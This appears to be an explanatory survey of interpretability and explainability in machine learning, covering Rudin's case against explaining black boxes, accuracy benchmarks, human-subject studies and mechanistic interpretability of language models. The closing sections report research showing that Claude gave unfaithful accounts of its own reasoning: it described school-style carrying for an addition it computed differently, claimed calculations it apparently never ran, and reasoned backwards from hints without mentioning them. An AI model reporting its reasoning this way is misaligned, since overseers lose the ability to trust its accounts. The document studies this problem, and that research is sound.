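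An accurate explanation can still be of little use. Rudin shows two heat maps of where an image classifier looked in a photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly the same. Both may correctly show where the network looked, but neither shows what it did with that part of the image.

Partial reasons also don't show what a model leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. Rudin thinks many judges may not know that it is missing. A judge would notice the omission if they could read the whole model, but not if they were told only that a defendant's age had raised the score.

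#### Errors and purposes

In Rudin's best-known illustration, an explanation model agrees with a black box 90 percent of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

The 90 percent figure measures agreement between outputs, however, and wrong outputs are the easiest errors to catch. The lender can run Ana's application through both the network and the two-rule list, see that they disagree, and decide not to send her the list. Comparing outputs would not expose the error in the formula with groups P and Q, which matches every score but includes an effect of group membership that doesn't exist. An explanation model with 90 percent agreement could therefore give the wrong reason in far more than 10 percent of cases. That possibility supports Rudin's distrust better than the 90 percent figure does.

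How much an error in an explanation matters depends on what people do with the explanation. Sokol and Flach mention underground maps, which distort distances but still let passengers find the right stop. The same map would mislead someone who wanted to walk. Engineers looking for faults can also use an imperfect explanation, because they can test whatever it suggests. Rudin accepts a similar point about a network that read chest X-rays and had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. She says that even explaining a black box would have revealed the problem.

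Neither Ana nor a defendant can run such tests, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. They expect every method to fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness. For instance, a surrogate might be good enough for applicants with no missed payments but misleading for everyone else.

### Whether interpretable models lose accuracy

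A hospital might accept imperfect explanations if the black box made better diagnoses than an interpretable model. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as income or age. DARPA illustrated the supposed trade-off with a graph in its 2016 call for proposals, but Rudin points out that it had no data behind it and no units on its axes.

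Rudin's own evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it improved performance much more, and the most accurate final models were sparse. In a 2018 competition, FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did equally well, and that an additive model she had helped develop won a prize.

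Rudin suggests that accurate simple models are likely to exist in many fields because a limited amount of data often allows many different models to fit almost equally well. She calls the models within a chosen distance of the best accuracy the *Rashomon set*, and argues that a large set probably contains at least one interpretable model. This does not guarantee such a model for any particular data set, and finding one may take a lot of computation.

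Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree that complex models are not necessarily more accurate when the data are well structured and the inputs are good. But they argue that complex models are more flexible, so a trade-off appears when the relationship is complicated and there are enough varied data to learn it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often real problems meet those two conditions.

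#### Recent benchmarks

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several kinds of model on six data sets. The black boxes were a five-layer neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The interpretable models included the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a separate curve for each input and sums the results. The version in the table also learns surfaces for pairs of inputs. Lower errors and higher AUCs are better, where AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

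| Data set and measure | Better of the two black boxes | EBM with pairs | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, error | 0.469 | 0.462 | 0.589 |
| Bike rentals, error | 40.6 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Wine quality, error | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Titanic survival, AUC | 0.852 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| Income, AUC | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| Diabetes, AUC | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

The EBM matches or slightly beats the better black box on four of the six data sets. Its error is 5 percent higher on the wine data and 22 percent higher on the bike rental data. XGBoost ran with its default settings, so tuning might have widened these gaps.

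Koike, however, doubts that people can interpret an EBM, because its curves are often too irregular to compare with what experts know. BAM, Koike's alternative, adds up 15 simple shapes, each a single smooth hill or valley over at most two inputs. In a smaller version for the Titanic data, one hill raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class. BAM does well on Titanic survival and diabetes, but its error is 26 percent higher than the better black box's on house prices and 62 percent higher on bike rentals. The apparent size of the trade-off therefore depends on how simple a model has to be to count as interpretable.

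*XNNTab* (2025) supports a similar conclusion. It reports F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, on seven data sets. The best of three black boxes beat both logistic regression and a decision tree on all seven, by 0.015 to 0.190. The paper's own model reduced the largest gap to 0.004. The paper calls this model fully interpretable, but it is a neural network that relies on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's hidden values as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time, so someone who wanted to work through the model by hand might not accept the label.

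*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons of black boxes with simpler models. It trained about 25 million models of 16 types on 51 data sets selected from 1,053. It ranks the types by Elo rating, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing. *Tabular Machine Learning*, a Codesota web page that reproduces ratings from June 2026, lists tuned linear models at 962 and boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, at roughly 1,430. With that gap, boosted trees should beat linear models about 94 percent of the time, but many of those wins could be tiny because Elo ratings don't measure the margin of a win.

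Linear models are also poor representatives of interpretable models. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods on 137 data sets with numerical outcomes, and linear models ranked near the bottom. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, ranked highest. The researchers found no stable ranking on 79 yes-or-no tasks. Their study included no black boxes, so it can't measure a trade-off between performance and interpretability, but a benchmark that compares black boxes only with linear regression will probably exaggerate one. Billa and colleagues describe *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), a study of newer additive models, as strong evidence against the trade-off.

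Erickson and colleagues found that on data sets with at most 10,000 training cases, a pretrained neural network called TabPFNv2 beat the other models by a large margin. This result is awkward for Rudin's argument, which predates such networks, because one might have expected simple models to compete best on small tables.

Still, these benchmarks keep the data fixed, whereas the improvements in the New York project came from correcting the data. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that reworking the inputs could change their ranking. Their results are good evidence that black boxes often perform best on unchanged data, but weaker evidence about a project in which people can read the model and then correct the data.

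### What the law could require

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The stronger rule would need a definition of "the same level". If two loan models differ by one percentage point in accuracy, the worse one makes 100 more mistakes among 10,000 applicants. A bank might call that a clear difference, while a regulator might accept it in return for rules that everyone can check. The rule would also have to specify what counts as interpretable. In Koike's results, it would exclude the black boxes on about four data sets if the interpretable model is an EBM, but on only two if it is BAM. The weaker rule avoids most of this difficulty because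 it only requires people to state the size of the gap, and they can then argue about whether it is worth accepting.

Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing time and expert knowledge to build. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to search for especially sparse models took much longer to train. Interpretable models can also be harder to profit from, since a company can't easily charge for each use of three published rules. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public. She also warns that an overly broad mandate could drive companies away from work that would benefit society.

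A black box can't always be replaced. Sokol and Flach point out that opaque models have the advantage on images and sound, and that explaining an old or inaccessible system after the fact may be the only option. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, allows for this by recommending interpretable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible".

### Using both

Leblanc, who recommends explanation tools even for interpretable models, accepts Rudin's claim that explanations are always wrong but argues that explanations of simple models are less wrong because there is less to leave out. Leblanc cites a study in which methods for ranking inputs by importance gave more similar rankings when a model had fewer inputs.

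Tools can also help detect unfairness. Model A doesn't use race, but its debt limit might still cause a much higher refusal rate for one group than another. Ana couldn't discover this from the three rules alone, because it also depends on who applies. Someone has to run the rules on real applications and count the refusals in each group.

The model can also be used to check the tool. If a tool attributed model A's refusal of Ana to her time in the job, anyone with the rules could see the mistake, because she is refused for her debts under rule 2, before rule 3 on her job applies. With model C, the same mistake could easily go unnoticed.

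## Experiments on whether people understand the models

Most definitions of interpretability and explainability refer to a person who understands something, so researchers can test a model or an explanation by giving it to people and measuring what they can do with it. For example, anyone with model A's three rules could notice if a tool gave the wrong reason for Ana's refusal, but it takes an experiment to find out whether people actually notice.

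### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that researchers largely judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation:

- Application-grounded: real users do a real task. Loan officers might decide on actual applications with and without model A's rules, while researchers count how many of the model's errors they catch.
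- Human-grounded: people do a simplified task. Volunteers with no banking experience might read the rules and answer questions about invented applicants.
- Functionally-grounded: nobody takes part, and a formal measure stands in for people's understanding. CORELS relies on such a measure when it adds a penalty for each rule.

Testing a system on a real task gives the strongest evidence because it tests what the system is for, but it takes up experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare the system's explanations with ones written by people, to see how much any explanation helps with the task. Counting a model's rules takes much less effort. They recommend such measures mostly for types of model that experiments have already shown people can understand, since otherwise researchers would be assuming that a model with fewer rules is easier to understand.

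### Predicting what a model will do

Two of the simplified tasks became standard. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a participant might read model A's rules and consider an applicant with debts of 30 percent of income, one missed payment and six months in the job. The right answer is "refuse", because none of the three rules applies and the model refuses by default. Someone who only remembered that the lender dislikes debt would probably say "approve".

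In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and has to say what would change it. Ana would be approved instead of refused if her debts fell to 40 percent of her income. A participant who suggests more time in her job has overlooked the order of the rules. Some researchers use an easier version in which they change the input themselves and ask the participant for the new output.

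Forward simulation can be too easy if the explanation reveals the output. A participant can add model C's three attribution scores for Ana to the average of 70 percent and get the network's output, 35 percent, without learning anything about how the network would treat another applicant. The counterfactual task is harder to pass this way.

Neither task quite tests simulatability in Lipton's sense, which requires a person to work through the model's calculations. A participant can predict an output correctly by guessing or by using general knowledge about loans. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation.

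### Tables, rules and weights

One of the early experiments compared different ways of writing down a classifier. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave inexperienced users problems to solve in credit scoring and recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on all three measures, and the users also found them easiest to use. As a decision table, model A would look like this:

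| Two or more missed payments? | Debts above 40 percent of income? | Same job for at least a year? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Either | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Approve |
| No | No | No | Refuse |

The table makes the same decisions as the rule list, but each row states all its conditions, so a reader doesn't have to remember which earlier rules didn't apply. Unordered rule sets have the same advantage. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people answered questions about unordered sets faster and more accurately than questions about ordered lists. Their written descriptions of what the model did were also three times as accurate for sets as for lists. This supports the argument, which Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, that sets are more interpretable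 than lists.

More recent evidence suggests that no explanation format is best for everything. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained one neural network to classify wines and another to classify mushrooms, then approximated each network with both a small decision tree and a list of weights. They assigned 340 people to see trees, weights or a mixture of the two. Each person did 40 forward and 40 counterfactual trials, some with the explanation on screen and some from memory.

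For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted the network's output correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for those who could see the weights. For wine, people working from memory were correct 72 percent of the time with the weights and 64 percent with the tree. On both data sets, accuracy fell significantly when the tree was no longer on screen, but not when the weights were removed. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees suited the mushroom data partly because its relationships were less linear.

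The counterfactual task was harder. For wine, people changed the network's output in 44 percent of trials with weights and 27 percent with trees. These figures do not measure understanding alone, because the researchers checked each change against the network, not the explanation. The trees and weights agreed with the networks on 90 percent of the experiment's cases, but their thresholds could still differ from the networks'. A participant could therefore read the tree perfectly, make the smallest change that would alter the tree's output, and fail because the tree was not faithful to the network.

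### What slows readers down

Some explanations take longer to use than others, even within one format. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length of rule sets, the number of newly defined concepts and how often conditions recurred. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the facts would affect its correctness.

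New concepts slowed people down most. A loan model, for example, might define a "strained borrower" as someone with two missed payments or debts above 40 percent, then use that name in later rules. Each extra concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line of rules added about one second. Repeated conditions had no statistically significant effect. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of naming it.

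These results suggest that CORELS counts the wrong thing, or at least not enough things, when it penalises every rule equally. But none of the variations significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already do the task fairly well, and the longest rule sets had only ten lines, not counting definitions. They are little help in predicting how an ordinary applicant would cope with model B's 5,000 rules.

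People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than to make simple predictions, and they made more errors. An explanation that is good enough for predicting an output may therefore be less useful to someone like Ana, who wants to know what she could change.

### Measures that stand in for people

Researchers can turn such results into a formula and then use it without further experiments. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) collected 334 responses to an online quiz about mathematical formulas. Some questions asked for a formula's output, to test simulatability. Others asked how the output behaved as one variable changed, to test decomposability. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted this estimate, in percent:

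interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × (size) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another)

A formula's size is the number of variables, constants and operations in it. Adding one more number to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it brings in a constant and an operation. Taking the cosine of the result adds only one operation but lowers the score by at least 4.1 points. A program that searches for short formulas would therefore treat the cosine as the smaller addition, although people find it much harder to understand.

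The estimate explains only about half of the variation in people's answers. It also combines two of Lipton's levels into one number, because Virgolin and colleagues assumed that both kinds of question measured interpretability equally well. A formula that people could calculate but not reason about might get the same score as one with the opposite problem.

Another substitute for human participants is a second AI model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model to predict another model's outputs and measures how much explanations improve the predictions. It justifies this method with earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's ratings of how useful explanations are. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model can predict outputs without using the explanation, so a correct prediction may not show that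 the explanation helped.

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models predicted whether a change in the inputs would raise another model's output, lower it or leave it about the same. They were right 53 percent of the time with Shapley values alone and 58 percent with an added explanation in words, which was not a significant difference. Always answering "higher" would have been right 47 percent of the time. People might use the added explanation differently from these two language models.

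### Learning from a machine's rules

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first documented test of Michie's ultra-strong criterion, that a program should teach people something they could not learn as well from the data alone. They defined a program's comprehensibility as people's average accuracy in classifying new cases after briefly studying the program and then putting it away.

The participants were 43 students who knew the programming language Prolog. They had to work out a relation between invented chemicals. The relation had the same structure as "grandparent", linking X to Y through a third chemical, Z. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules, had found it from a few examples. One group of 22 students tried to find it from the same examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on a test. After reading Metagol's rules, they scored an average of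 5.24 on a similar test.

Practice might explain part of this improvement, since the students were taking the test for the second time. But a separate group of 21 students who saw the rules without first trying to find them scored 4.33, which was not significantly lower. The students therefore seem to have learned something from the rules that they could not learn from the examples. The experiment does not show that people without a background in logic would benefit, or that longer rules would work as well.

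An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 78 students, tested whether understanding rules is connected with recognising what they are about. Students who correctly named the "ancestor" relation averaged 5.75 correct answers out of seven, compared with 3.08 for those who named it incorrectly. Recognising the relation may have helped them answer the questions, but being good at the questions may also have helped them recognise it.

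Some of the same researchers later tried to automate the teaching. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had a program learn to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that rules out about half of the possible faults. Language models then explained this strategy in plain English. The researchers analysed results from 144 people, of whom 40 learned without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short ones by experts. All of them then chose tests to find a fault in a circuit, a blocked water pipe and a number in an ordered list.

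The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks, although language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations highly. In two other fields, the judges preferred such explanations to templates that had helped people in earlier experiments. Ai and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too long for the task and that the judges did not mark them down for this. Among the 56 people who had done best on their first question, those who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who had no explanation. This result needs to be repeated because it came from an exploratory analysis of a small group.

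The newer study does not overturn the 2018 result, because its participants read different material and learned a different skill. But it shows that a system with a correct symbolic rule and a fluent explanation can still fail the ultra-strong criterion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also concludes from Michie's scale that researchers should test whether people can use an explanation correctly.

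### Following a model and catching its mistakes

A loan officer who uses a model needs to predict its output, follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested these abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 people in total.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and it was shown either with its weights visible or as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models' rounded predictions for the typical ones were identical, so only the presentation of the model differed. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then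 gave their own estimate of the price. A control group estimated prices without a model.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind those who saw none. Lipton would probably call both transparent models simulatable, since anyone can work out eight multiplications on paper in a few minutes. Participants received a flat payment and may not have thought the arithmetic worth the effort, so the results show how people use a transparent model but may understate how well they could predict its output.

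People were better at simulating the clear two-input model, but they did not follow it more closely. On typical apartments, their estimates were as far from the model's predictions as those of people who used the eight-input black box. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price. They reported slightly more confidence in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

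To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to this price than people who saw the model as a black box. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not clearly differ in how closely they followed the model.

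In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and transparency no longer affected how well they corrected the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and that people who had simulated the model well might have become attached to its high price. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the simulation step. People still corrected the clear model less than the black box, so simulating the model first can't be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual combination, this difference was no longer significant.

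This fits the idea that the weights distracted people, but it is not conclusive. With the message, people didn't have to notice for themselves, so it might have removed the difference whatever the cause. The experiments also covered only laypeople, house prices and linear models. The researchers say the results might differ with rule lists or expert users.

### One ability or three

DARPA's description of explainable AI lists understanding, trust and management together, but the apartment experiments suggest that achieving one does not necessarily achieve the others. People were better at simulating the clear two-input model's predictions, but they did not follow it measurably more or less closely, and in three of the four experiments they were less able to correct its worst mistakes.

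People with the black box were worse at predicting the model's prices for apartments, but better at seeing that its price for the strange apartment was wrong. These results can differ because simulating a model requires knowledge of the model, while correcting it also requires knowledge of apartments and attention to the one at hand. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measures how well people predict an AI's decisions from explanations. It calls this ability a "minimal requirement" and separates it from how well people and AI perform together. The ability may be necessary for understanding the model, but it does not seem necessary for correcting a particular mistake.

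The abilities are still connected. The researchers invented the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue it, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency can help someone who has time to look for a model's weaknesses, although someone pricing one apartment after another does not use it this way.

Trust is harder to classify, because more of it is not always better. People should follow a good prediction and reject a bad one, so a high score on a measure of how closely they follow the model is good in the first case and bad in the second. People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision aids in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much, while short explanations or none had the opposite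 effects.

Forward simulation alone is not an adequate test for a definition such as Miller's, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, because a participant could learn to predict a network's refusals from examples without knowing what causes them. The counterfactual task is a better test, since it requires people to know which facts the output depends on, but it doesn't test whether they would notice a bad decision. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition requires a system's functioning to be clear to its audience, which forward simulation can test reasonably well if the participants belong to that audience.

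Evidence from real audiences and complicated models is harder to find. In a survey completed in 2022, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ma (2024) found that most experiments with people used simple models and that researchers had studied rule-based explanations less than scores or examples. A bank that publishes model A so that its loan officers can catch the model's mistakes would need to test whether they can, using its own officers and some applications that the rules get wrong.

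## What the terms mean for large language models

A bank could also give Ana's application to a large language model, a neural network that continues text. The network takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If a clerk typed in Ana's details and asked for a decision, the reply might be "refuse", followed by a clear paragraph about her debts.

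The network behind that paragraph is at least as opaque as model C's. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and the company does not understand how its Claude models do most of what they do. Yet a language model can give an account of its decision without an attached tool. It therefore looks very explainable to someone who wants only an understandable account, but hardly interpretable to someone who wants to follow the mechanism.

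### Reverse engineering a trained network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a trained network performs. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes an early definition that compares this to reconstructing readable source code from a finished program. The researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together carry out some task, and test them by changing a part and watching the output.

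Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Inside the network they found features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) for "Dallas is in Texas" and then for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The network therefore used the intermediate step and had not simply memorised the answer.

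By Lipton's classification this work is post hoc, because it applies further methods to a trained network that nobody considers transparent. Rudin would presumably call it explaining a black box. It is still called "interpretability" because the field already had that name when Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020. Much of machine learning was then about classifying images, and the usual interpretability method was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the classification. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to doubt.

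The name "interpretability" also fits because the researchers use post hoc methods to answer Lipton's question about transparency, "How does the model work?" These methods leave the network unchanged but let people follow more of it, much as Clancey made one of MYCIN's rules readable by drawing it as a graph.

"Mechanistic" has its own problems. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use:

- Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, between its input and its output.
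- Broad technical: any research that describes a network's internals, such as its weights.
- Narrow cultural: any research by the mechanistic interpretability community, which has close ties to AI safety.
- Broad cultural: any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

Suppose a researcher notices that one unit becomes more active whenever a text mentions debt. This finding is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, but the narrow technical sense also requires the researcher to change the unit and see a different output. Model C's attribution tool uses only inputs and outputs, so it meets neither technical definition, though the broad cultural one would include it. The narrow cultural definition depends on who did the work. Researchers in language processing were studying the insides of networks by 2016, often with similar methods, but much of their work is not called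 mechanistic.

Even the narrow technical meaning does not specify how much of the path from input to output a researcher must explain. For example, a language model given "ABABA" can predict "B" with the help of induction heads. These are attention heads, parts of the network that fetch information from earlier tokens. Some find an earlier "A" and others retrieve the token that followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept this as a mechanism, but note that some researchers want an explanation of the complete path, including how the network recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier "A" to its output.

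*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes four conditions for an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells them out. An explanation must be about the network itself and not, say, the program that picks the next token. It must also refer to real entities within the network, give a step-by-step causal chain, and make testable predictions. The LIME-style formula for Ana fails the second condition because its weight of −2.18 for a missed payment corresponds to no part of the 11-parameter network.

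All four conditions apply to explanations, and none requires the model to be simple or readable. "Interpretability" in this phrase therefore refers to a kind of research, which researchers can do very well even on a network that is not interpretable.

### Whether a neuron has one job

Such research could still make a network more decomposable, in Lipton's sense that each of its parts has a meaning a person can state. The obvious parts are the individual units, or neurons. Even in the 11-parameter network, unit u was hard to name, and units in large networks seemed much harder. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

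Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones because the concepts rarely interfere with each other. If so, studying individual neurons can't reliably separate those concepts, so many researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract cleaner features. But a sparse autoencoder is a second model that approximates the first, and its features might describe the autoencoder better than they describe the network. Rudin raised a similar worry about surrogate models.

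In 2026 several groups returned to using neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons described a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders did, and used neurons to trace circuits. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea.

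Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. About 7 percent of poles have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The 90 and 1.7 percent figures come from different models and measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much networks have changed.

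The 90 percent also depends on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that both have in common. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense given the one before, but someone told only that the neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself", and Lipton's definition requires an intuitive meaning. Cammarata concedes that the percentage changes with the threshold for weak activity and with what one views as a single thing, and offers it as a rough indication.

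Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on a newer Qwen model. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the descriptions to predict, with 95 percent accuracy, whether a neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is much easier to tell from a passage about Colorado, for example, than a passage about Utah would be.

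*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. It describes a neuron in a Llama model that helps to produce the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two roles if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by what it adds to the output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

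Some researchers doubt the optimistic reading. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. These views could both be true even if most neurons have one main job, because a person can know what every part does without knowing how the parts work together.

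The number of neurons a large language model uses makes it harder to interpret. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in use in each layer, for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent. In a network of 40 layers, that would still leave 12,800 neurons at work on a single token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the results of allowing the same rise in error in 23 open models of different sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

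A large language model may therefore be coming to resemble model B, which has 5,000 rules that each make sense but are too many for anyone to keep in mind. The language model is harder to understand, though, because a rule in model B states exactly what it does, while a neuron's description is a summary that somebody has to test. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete decomposition, but in December 2026 Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year towards work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months.

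### Carrying the one

Tracing a model's computation also lets researchers compare it with the model's own account. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two parallel paths through the network. One estimates the sum roughly, and the other works out the last digit exactly. Because 6 and 9 add up to 15, the sum must end in 5. If the estimate is somewhere from 88 to 97, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

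When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, its reply gave the standard school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9. This reply is a *self-explanation*, a model's own written statement of how or why it produced an output. The explanation is short, easy to follow and arithmetically correct, but the researchers found no such procedure in the network.

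Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, whereas it had to develop its own way of doing them. If so, its explanation describes how people add and contains little information about how the network reached its answer.

As long as the network adds correctly, the school method predicts its answer every time, so the self-explanation has perfect fidelity without being faithful, and comparing outputs would not reveal the difference. The difference would matter once the network made mistakes. Someone who believed the self-explanation would expect failures to carry the 1, which give answers that are ten too low, such as 85 instead of 95. A poor estimate could just as well produce 105.

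A reasoning model writes out its steps, often at length, before it gives an answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Some of this text matches the model's computation. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. But when the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, and the researchers could find no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to that answer.

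Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. The addition example is more convincing than the cosine one because the researchers found the method the network used, and it differed from the one the network described.

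Language models can sometimes report on their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activity and then looked at what the model wrote about its own state. In some scenarios the model detected the insertion and named the concept correctly, so its report depended on its internal state and was more than a plausible guess. Whether a model's explanation of itself is true therefore has to be tested case by case.

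### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing a circuit for every answer would take too long, so most tests of written reasoning use a quicker method. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint very probably made the difference, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In Ana's case, a clerk might add the sentence "The branch manager expects a refusal". If the model's decision changes from "approve" to "refuse" and its reasoning discusses only her debts, the reasoning has left out what changed the result.

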